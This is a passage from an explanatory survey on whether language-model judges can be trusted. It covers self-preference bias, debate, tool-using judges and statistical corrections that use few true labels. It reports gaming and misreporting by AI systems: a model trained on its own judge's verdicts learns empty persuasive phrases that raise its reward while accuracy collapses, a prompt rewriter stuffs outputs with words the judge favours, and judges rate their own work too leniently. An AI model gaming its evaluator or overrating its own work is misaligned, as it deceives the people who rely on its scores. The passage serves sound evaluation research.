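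In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) applied a baseline of this kind to reproductions of four well-known studies. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After the correction, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one, and half of the reported values lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

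Without true labels, an evaluator can hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, have each of J models answer a question and then rank all J answers, with 1 as the best rank. The rank bias of model j is

D_j = (average rank of j's answer from the other J−1 judges) − (rank of j's answer from judge j)

A positive value means the model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. The following made-up example has four models, and each column contains one judge's ranking.

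| Answer by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average from other judges | Rank bias | Win rate of own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | +0.33 | 67% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | +1.33 | 67% |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 | +1.00 | 33% |

Model A wins every comparison it judges, but the other judges agree with it, so its rank bias is zero. Model D moved its own answer up a place but still loses most of its comparisons. Model B has a small positive bias only because judge C moved its own answer up, which pushed B's down. With J judges who would otherwise agree on the order, this side effect inflates the average bias by a factor of J/(J−1), which is 4/3 for the four judges here and 8/7 for eight.

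The other judges are only a point of comparison, and they can be wrong. A model may be right to rank its own answer higher than they do if it has information they lack.

### Medical answers

Ansari and colleagues applied this measure to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians and ranked the answers without seeing which model had written them. All eight favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, or about 1.07 after dividing by 8/7. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

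GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. Its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also put them near the top, at about 2.0 on average. Its bias of 0.97 was therefore almost the largest possible, which makes it hard to compare with the biases of lower-ranked models. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, and both ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, even though their win rates of 30.2% and 18.8% alone would suggest no self-preference.

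GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers raw scores 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. It is a strict grader, so the difference in scores reflects both strictness and self-preference. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so it is unknown whether the models' own rankings or the other judges' better reflect clinical quality.

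### Objective rubrics

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict. They took yes-or-no criteria from a coding benchmark's unit tests and from an instruction-following benchmark. For each judge, they divided its false accept rate on its own failures by its average false accept rate on the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

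On code, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Both results are possible because a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20 and could still be right most of the time. But its accuracy on other models' programs would be a very misleading guide to how well it grades itself. On instruction following, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1.

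The researchers also studied HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria include subjective qualities such as tone. They had no true verdicts for it, so they used the majority vote of five judges. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Such errors could reorder a leaderboard of closely matched models. Llama 4 Maverick and several other judges showed no self-preference. Judges were more prone to self-preference on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

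### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested judges only on pairs of answers that two separate models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus the corresponding share when neither answer was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had shares of 74.1% and 43.4%, a difference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shares of 19.3% and 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral.

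The subtraction probably does not remove general preferences for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes these too. In pairs without the judge's own answer, either answer can be the designated target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently, whatever style it preferred. A judge that both writes and favours long answers would still receive a positive score. Even so, the negative results show that a model can grade its own work too harshly.

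### True and false authorship labels

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, took the models' writing out of the comparison. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then the same models rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges whose ratings barely varied (at least 81% fell on two adjacent scores). The remaining difference was 0.003 points.

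In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection either as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its average rating by 0.43 points compared with labelling it as another model's, and the effect was the same whoever had made the selection. Most judges raised their ratings for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

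The researchers repeated this test with 90 research proposals written by the models and rewritten in a uniform style. A label saying that the grader had written the proposal raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered ratings of feasibility by 0.12. These shifts are small, but they would matter in a system that asks a model to improve "your previous answer" and then grade the result.

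### Possible causes

Self-recognition is one possible explanation for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and Pombal and colleagues found a similar correlation. The label experiment shows that labelling an output as the model's own can be enough to change its rating. But in the medical study, naming the model that wrote each output reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The results may differ because a phrase such as "your own selection" is unambiguous, whereas a model may fail to identify which product name is its own.

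Another possible explanation for self-preference is familiar wording. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) argue that judges tend to treat likely text as good text, which favours text resembling their own. Chae and colleagues count their first experiment as evidence against this, because each model had characteristic choices that should have been familiar to it. However, none of the judges had written the sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about familiar wording. Pombal and colleagues tested the idea more directly and found that self-preference correlated less with how likely the judge found the text than with the text's length.

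Longer answers get better ratings. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Length alone does not explain why a model rates its own answer higher than other judges do, since they all see the same text. The models also showed less self-preference on answers that were longer than usual for them, but more on longer consultations.

Shared errors could explain much of the coding result. A model that misreads a problem while writing a program may misread it again while grading. A model also normally submits a program because it considers the program correct, so the failures that reach the grader are mostly ones the model could not detect. Other models' failures have not been screened by the grader in this way. A model can therefore have a high false accept rate on its own failures without favoring its own work.

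Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out a simpler version of this explanation, that strong models make mistakes that any judge would find hard to see. They grouped the problems by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder ones. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group. Grouping the problems this way controls for general difficulty, but not for difficulty specific to one model, which is what shared errors would produce. Whether shared errors are the cause matters to a developer mainly when choosing a remedy, because hiding authorship cannot correct them.

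### Changing the prompt or the judge

Hiding authorship is easy and removes the effect of explicit labels, but almost all of the self-preference remained in the medical study, where the judges ranked unlabelled answers. Giving those judges more detailed criteria in a rubric barely reduced the average bias, from 1.26 places to 1.22. In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, grading against a rubric produced much less self-preference than choosing between two outputs, but about as much as giving each output a score.

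Yang and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, whereas Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction with greater reasoning effort on instruction following.

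A judge from another model family (a developer's line of related models) addresses more of the possible causes, since it is less likely to share the writer's style and errors. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's judgement of itself, so it does not show how much a model favours its relatives alone. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for judging, but warn that models trained on overlapping data may still share a bias. A panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on instruction following without eliminating it. Pombal and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the panel's accurate judges and only partly to its mix of families. An evaluator with some true labels can also measure the remaining error rates and correct for them.

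### Giving the judge tools

A judge with tools can run a program, look up a claim or inspect the files that an agent changed, which gives it evidence that neither it nor the writer produced from memory. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges that use tools or several cooperating components with three ordinary judges trained to reason before answering. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges recognise subtle errors despite differences in style, the tool-using TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, while the ordinary judges scored between 70.4% and 73.9%. The other four in its group scored between 50.2% and 66.9%. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge 67.7%.

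The systems also use different models, so these figures do not isolate the effect of tools. You et al. add that benchmarks with fixed pairs of answers only partly test a judge's ability to gather evidence. In the cost example above, access to the source decided the verdict.

A simpler program can sometimes replace the judge. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a text. In answers based on source passages, it found 92.7% of the errors, versus 91.5% for a language-model judge that was also given the source, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it performed close to chance on summaries, which paraphrase their sources.

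### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge may be too weak to find an error but able to confirm one that somebody else points out. Debate is meant to make use of this by having models argue in front of the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

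The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
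| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the Qwen gain on code shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 points without making it reject many more right ones. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, we cannot tell from this experiment which condition matters more.

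Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds of argument, so a single independent critique may be enough. In all five pairings, the debater and the judge came from the same family, which suggests that a model can benefit from criticism by another model in its family. But the judge could check the answers to these tasks by reasoning about code or grids. Elasky and colleagues did not test essays, research plans or other work where a persuasive objection is harder to verify.

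### Training on a judge's verdicts

The strongest evidence for self-grading comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, without giving it the answers. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Across six runs, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and closely followed that of a model trained on true labels. Part of this rise may come from learning to put the final answer in the required format, but the model trained on true labels could learn that too.

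At first, the judge's verdicts were therefore accurate enough to replace the labels. It made little difference whether the judge was a frozen copy of the original model or changed along with the model in training. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to write text that made the judge more likely to answer "Yes", whether or not the solution was right.

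Averaging the verdicts of four models from different developers made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The model in training found patterns that most of the judges accepted. So a panel that reduces self-preference in a single evaluation may offer little protection when a model can learn from the panel's verdicts. Showing the judge the true answer for 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

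### Judges inside a self-improvement loop

Wahi spent months running self-improvement loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment. In one loop, the judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations. The prompt rewriter began to fill every explanation with words that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

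Using the judge's comments to revise individual outputs can make them worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise answers to prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required format. When the comments came from a judge that could not see the task, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and it fell further with each additional round. It fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%.

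Shared blind spots are harder to notice than these failures because the outputs can look normal. All the agents and judges in Wahi's system came from one model family. In one case, a judge rated a code library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error and contained live passwords. If the next version of the model writes code this way, a judge from the same family will probably approve it. Asking the judge again would not help, and updating it would help only if the update happened to correct its view of such code.

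Comparing the new version with the old one has the same problem. The comparison does not reveal mistakes that both versions make and the judge accepts. Self-preference may also make the new version look like an improvement when it is the judge, while an old version acting as judge may favour answers like its own and reject real improvements that differ from them.

Wahi responded by separating the roles. One component proposes a change, another reviews it, and fixed rules can reject it whatever the reviewer decides. The system keeps some cases hidden from the components that write and review changes. On the largest collection, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on the 81 contract cases used for improvement and 10.5 points, or two more passes, on the 19 hidden cases. The similar gains are some evidence that the system had not simply memorised the cases it was working on. But a language model graded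 both groups, so the system could have raised both scores equally by finding a way to satisfy the judge without doing better work.

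## Correcting judges with other judges and a few true labels

An evaluator who suspects a judge of errors can compare it with other judges or check some of its verdicts against true labels. Comparing judges takes little work, but it only works if they make different mistakes. Checking against true labels works even if the judges make the same mistakes, but when the judge is no better than the model under test, using its verdicts reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half.

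### Ranking three models without labels

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and nobody knows the right answers. In *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024) propose letting each model judge the other two. Each judge uses its own answers as the answer key and votes against whichever model matches fewer of them. A model with two votes against it comes last. Like a majority vote, the method relies on right answers coinciding more often than wrong ones.

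For example, suppose that out of ten questions, model A answers questions 1 to 8 correctly, model B questions 1 to 6 and model C questions 1 to 4. If no two models give the same wrong answer, they match only where both are right. A matches B on six questions and C on four, so A votes against C. B matches A on six and C on four, so B also votes against C. C therefore comes last, which is the correct ranking.

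Now suppose B and C give the same wrong answers to questions 7, 8 and 9. Nobody's accuracy has changed, but the matches have.

| Pair | Matches if all wrong answers differ | Matches if B and C share three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 7 |

B now matches C more often than it matches A, so it votes against A. C also votes against A, so the best of the three models comes last. More questions of the same kind would only confirm the wrong ranking.

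Dhurandhar and colleagues work out how much sharing the method can tolerate. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the accuracies, and let m be the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. A and B are both right on at least p_A + p_B − 1 of the questions, because at worst their errors never fall on the same question. C can match either of them on at most p_C + m. Both will therefore vote against C if

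p_C < p_A + p_B − 1 − m

With accuracies of 95%, 90% and 70%, the method is safe as long as m is below 15 percentage points. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the models in the example fail it even when m is zero, yet C still comes last.

Models share errors most often when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, and in simulations the method ranked models very poorly when there were few options. Longer texts leave more room for different mistakes. Dhurandhar and colleagues ranked 40 models on 3,000 news-summarisation prompts by repeating the three-way comparison and measuring how many word pairs two summaries shared. Agreement with the true ranking was about 0.89 (1 means identical), compared with 0.81 for a method that used the most common word pairs as the answer key. But the "true" ranking came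 from counting word pairs shared with a reference summary, so the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a crude metric, which may differ from a human ranking. In a small test with four dialogue models, the method agreed with three human annotators about the best and worst models but swapped the middle two.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

A latent-class model estimates how often each judge is wrong. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene introduced it in 1979 to estimate the error rates of human observers. The "latent class" is the hidden true verdict on each output, correct or wrong. Each judge has its own false accept rate and false reject rate, and the model assumes that judges err independently given the true verdict. An algorithm looks for the error rates that best fit the observed verdicts. It uses its current error rates to estimate how likely each output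 is to be correct, uses those estimates to update the error rates, and repeats.

A simplified case can be solved by hand. Suppose each judge is equally likely to err on correct and wrong outputs, and let u_A, u_B and u_C be the judges' accuracies. Judges A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

g_AB = u_A u_B + (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B)

which is the same as 2g_AB − 1 = (2u_A − 1)(2u_B − 1). Three judges give three such equations, and combining them isolates one judge:

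(2u_A − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1)

If A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so u_A is 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.80 for B and 0.70 for C. The equations have a second solution in which all three judges are worse than chance, so the evaluator must also assume that most of them are better than chance.

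In this example, if B and C made errors independently, they would both be wrong on 6% of outputs. Suppose they are both wrong on 15% instead, perhaps because they learned the same misconception. Their accuracies stay at 80% and 70%, but they agree on 80% of outputs instead of 62%.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
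| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best judge again looks like the worst. The three agreement rates would not reveal the problem, because estimating three accuracies uses all three rates and leaves none for a check. With more judges, some pairs might agree more than the model can explain, but that would not show which judges were right.

### Larger panels

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses agreement more simply. A pool of models writes questions, answers them and judges the answers. The system weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the panel's, and each question by how much the models' scores on it vary. A question that every model answers equally well therefore has no effect on the ranking.

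The main test ranked 13 models, from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with one billion parameters, on public science and reasoning questions with known answers. The rank correlation with the true order (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) was 0.88 for a plain average of the judges' scores and 0.95 with both kinds of weight. Adding a judge that scored at random lowered the correlation to 0.85 for the plain average and left it at 0.95 for the weighted one.

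This is a favourable setting, because the models differ widely in ability and the questions have objective answers. On a set of code and summarisation tasks, the panel's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with automatic scores based on reference texts. Weighting the judges raised the correlation to 0.25, while a latent-class model did worse, at 0.18. The best single judge beat the panel with 0.31, but the worst scored −0.04, and an evaluator without labels could not have known which to pick. Similarity to a reference text is itself a rough measure of quality, so the judges' errors are not the only reason for the low correlations.

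Apartsin and Aperstein also tested how many bad judges the panel could tolerate. Six judges with random scores did little harm to the weighted result, because random scores do not agree with each other or with the other judges' scores. But when five judges shared the same systematic error and only four were good, the five received all the weight and the ranking was inverted. They sensibly recommend choosing judges from different vendors to make such a majority less likely, but agreement within the panel cannot confirm that this has worked.

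They also measured how consistent the panel was. Two selected judges had a reliability of 0.70, which fell to 0.40 as the researchers added two judges that agreed less with the others. The reliability statistic measures agreement, so two judges with identical errors would also score high.

### Anchoring the panel with twenty labels

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) add a few true labels in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*. Their method, SSME (semi-supervised model evaluation), is for classifiers, which give each example a probability for each of a few classes. They point out that classifiers built for the same task tend to make similar predictions, so Dawid and Skene's assumption of independent errors is implausible.

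SSME instead estimates the joint distribution of all the classifiers' probabilities within each true class. The labelled examples show roughly where each class lies, and the many unlabelled ones refine the estimate of its distribution. The method then calculates how likely each class is for every unlabelled example, draws labels at random with those probabilities, and computes the classifiers' accuracy as if the drawn labels were real. The final estimate is the average over many such draws.

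Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five two-class tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and flagging toxic comments, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. Its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest alternative. Using the 20 labels alone gave errors 5.6 times as large as SSME's. With 100 labels, they were 1.6 times as large. SSME's advantage was also smaller for classifiers based on language models, where it reduced the error by a factor of 2.3.

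In all these tests, the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution. If the new examples were harder or of a different kind, the labelled ones would no longer show where each class lies. SSME could also fail if most of the classifiers made the same confident mistake and the 20 labels included few examples of it.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Shared errors are a particular problem when the model under test is better than every available judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the evaluator uses its answers as the key. Two newer models get right everything the judge does, plus some questions it gets wrong, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. Each loses a point when it corrects the judge and gains one when it repeats the judge's mistake, so the 85% model scores 95% and the 95% model scores 85%.

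Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens for any group of two-class classifiers that improve on the judge in this way. Real models rarely improve so neatly, but the effect also appears in practice. The researchers used the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, to rank ten leading models, and the order changed considerably. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time but chose its wrong answers at random barely changed the order. A judge's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably show whether its rankings are right, because the overlap between its errors and the models' errors matters more.

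### Adding the judge's average error

True labels can remove this bias. The evaluator has the judge grade N outputs of the model under test, and obtains true labels for a further n outputs, which the judge also grades. Let y be the true verdict on an output (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and v the judge's verdict. The estimated accuracy is

(average of v over the N outputs) + (average of y − v over the n labelled outputs)

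Suppose the judge accepts 72% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 200 labelled outputs it accepts 74%, although only 66% are correct. It therefore overestimates accuracy by 8 points on the labelled outputs, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled ones is 72 − 8 = 64%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because v is added once and subtracted once and so cancels out. The correction based on the pass-rate formula has a weakness that this one avoids, which is that it may use error rates measured on another model. But this correction requires labels for a random sample of the evaluated model's own outputs, so the evaluator has to collect new labels for every model.

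Being right on average does not make a single estimate precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(v)/N + Var(y − v)/n

Grading more outputs can bring the first term arbitrarily close to zero, but only more labels reduce the second. An estimate from the labels alone has variance Var(y)/n, so the correction helps only if Var(y − v) is less than Var(y). Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, so that Var(y) is 0.09. If the judge errs on 12% of the outputs, equally often in each direction, then Var(y − v) is 0.12. Even with unlimited grading, the variance of the corrected estimate would be a third higher than that of the estimate from the labels alone.

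To avoid this, the evaluator can give the judge's contribution a weight λ:

(average of y over the labelled outputs) + λ × (average of v over the N outputs − average of v over the labelled outputs)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. With unlimited judged outputs, the variance is Var(y − λv)/n. It is lowest when λ equals the covariance of y and v divided by Var(v), and its value is then

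Var(y)(1 − c²)/n

where c is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the true one. This is the variance that n/(1 − c²) labels would give without a judge. If c is 0.6, then 1 − c² is 0.64, and 200 labels are worth about 312. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.3 points. Doubling the value of the labels takes a correlation of about 0.71, and multiplying it by five takes about 0.89.

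### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same information, provided that verdicts are either right or wrong and the evaluator chooses the outputs at random. They then ask how high the correlation can be when the judge is no better than the model under test. Let g be the share of the model's outputs on which the judge's verdict is right, and let p be the model's true accuracy. If

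0.5 ≤ g ≤ p

then c² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the labels, which means that it can at best halve the number needed, however many outputs it grades.

On two-class questions where the judge's answers serve as the answer key, g is the judge's own accuracy. The condition then means that the judge is no better than the model at the same questions. On other tasks, g is the judge's accuracy at grading answers, which can be higher than its accuracy at solving the problems.

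A high g is not enough. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 outputs right, and the judge's verdict is also right on 90 of the 100. The judge then makes as many errors as the model, and their effect depends on which outputs the judge misjudges.

| The judge's ten errors | c² | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten correct outputs | 0.44 | 360 |
| Rejects five correct outputs and accepts five wrong ones | 0.20 | 249 |
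| Accepts all ten wrong outputs | 0 | 200 |

The judge in the last row accepts everything, so it is right 90% of the time but provides no information. Without a judge, an evaluator would need 900 labels to measure this model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. Even the judge in the first row would only reduce that to 500.

The savings that Dorner and colleagues found in practice were usually smaller than the limit. They used the correlations between judges' verdicts and true ones on MMLU, and between GPT-4's preferences and human experts' on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Even assuming unlimited judged outputs, no judge helped as much as doubling the number of labels would have, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. In earlier studies by other groups, the correction rarely helped more than adding 50% more labels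 would have. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends only on how g compares with p.

### Ways around the limit

The limit is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the true labels can be worth up to four times their number. This is possible even for the best models on tasks where checking is much easier than solving. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove that, under a similar condition, the factor of two also applies to the weighted correction. With probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

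*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving with a much stronger judge. Claude Opus 4.6 graded three weaker models (Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B) on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each. The researchers wanted to estimate how each model's accuracy changed with a property of the question, such as its difficulty or length. They used six signals for every answer, including the judge's average score, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence, and calculated separate weights for the signals at each level of difficulty or length.

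With 50 to 200 labels, the mean squared error was on average about 5.5 times smaller than with the labels alone. This is consistent with the theorem, since Opus presumably made far fewer mistakes in grading than the weaker models made in answering. But the same method reduced the error by only about 5% when the judge's average score was the only signal, so a strong judge was not sufficient.

A method can also avoid the limit by accepting some bias. SSME does this when it relies on an estimated distribution of the classifiers' probabilities, which may be wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, but keeps those error rates within a plausible range. It calculates the range from the same few labels, so the range narrows as more labels become available. If the true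 error rates lie outside the range, the estimate is biased. The method's mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. With separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative.

### The Bradley–Terry model

When judges compare outputs in pairs, the usual way to turn their choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score s. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is

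P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. An algorithm chooses the scores that make the observed preferences most likely. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The basic model treats all judges alike. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the score difference by a factor for each judge. The larger the factor, the more reliably the judge notices small differences, and a judge with a factor near zero chooses almost at random. The method estimates these factors together with the scores, without any labels. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, its ranking of 20 models had a correlation of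 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when all ten judges counted equally.

In simulations, ignoring the differences between judges produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around estimates that were still biased. But Xu, Tan and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent, and their factors measure how well each judge follows the ranking the method has learned. If most judges prefer long answers, the method can learn a ranking that favours length and give the most weight to the judges that share this preference.

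### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from bias

It seems natural to correct for a preference like this by adding it to the model. Let x be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let β be the strength of the judge's preference for length. The score difference becomes

(s_A − s_B) + β(x_A − x_B)

and an algorithm can estimate β together with the scores. In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that the comparisons contain no information about how to divide the total between quality and bias. Suppose a judge prefers a certain long answer to a certain short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a total difference of 1. At least three explanations fit equally well.

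| Long answer's lead in quality | Preference for length β | Total | Long answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

The long answer could be better, equally good or worse. Comparing it with other long answers does not help, because raising the quality of every long answer by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. Lowering the quality scores of all long answers can therefore offset any increase in β. In 48 sets of comparisons by real judges, changing β made no difference to how well the model fitted the data. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

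Software that reports a "debiased" score must therefore get the division between quality and bias from somewhere else. It usually comes from a built-in assumption that quality is unrelated to length, so anything correlated with length counts as bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this on answers they had assembled from true and false statements, so they knew each answer's quality. They added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some answers, regardless of quality. For five competent but biased judges, the ranking found more of the five best answers after the correction, an increase of 20 to 32 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, for example, the share found rose from 50% to 82%. The correction made no difference for most of the stronger judges, which had little bias to begin with.

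The correction worked there because the assumption was true by design. In a set of real summaries, people tended to rate longer ones higher, and the same correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43% because it removed real differences in quality along with the bias. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

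A few trusted comparisons can show whether the correction is justified. Xu, Zeng and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In tests on 60 sets of answers, this rule never applied a harmful correction when it had ten or more trusted comparisons. Even with 40, however, it applied a useful correction only 59% of the time.

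An evaluator can also show the judge a short and a long version of the same answer. If both are equally good, any preference between them comes from their length or order. Swapping the order separates these two effects, which also makes position preferences easy to measure. The method works for length and formatting because an evaluator can change them without changing the content. It cannot measure a judge's false belief about chemistry, because an answer that shares the belief and one that corrects it are not equally good.

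### What each method needs to know about its judge

The methods differ in what the evaluator must know or assume.

| Method | True labels | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Voting among three models | None | Models rarely give the same wrong answer |
| Latent-class model | None | Judges err independently, and most are better than chance |
| Weighting judges by agreement, as in CoEval | None | Judges with a shared error do not outnumber the good ones |
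| SSME | 20 to 100 in the tests | Labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution |
| Adding the judge's average error | A random sample for each model | Nothing about the judge, but a weak one saves few labels |
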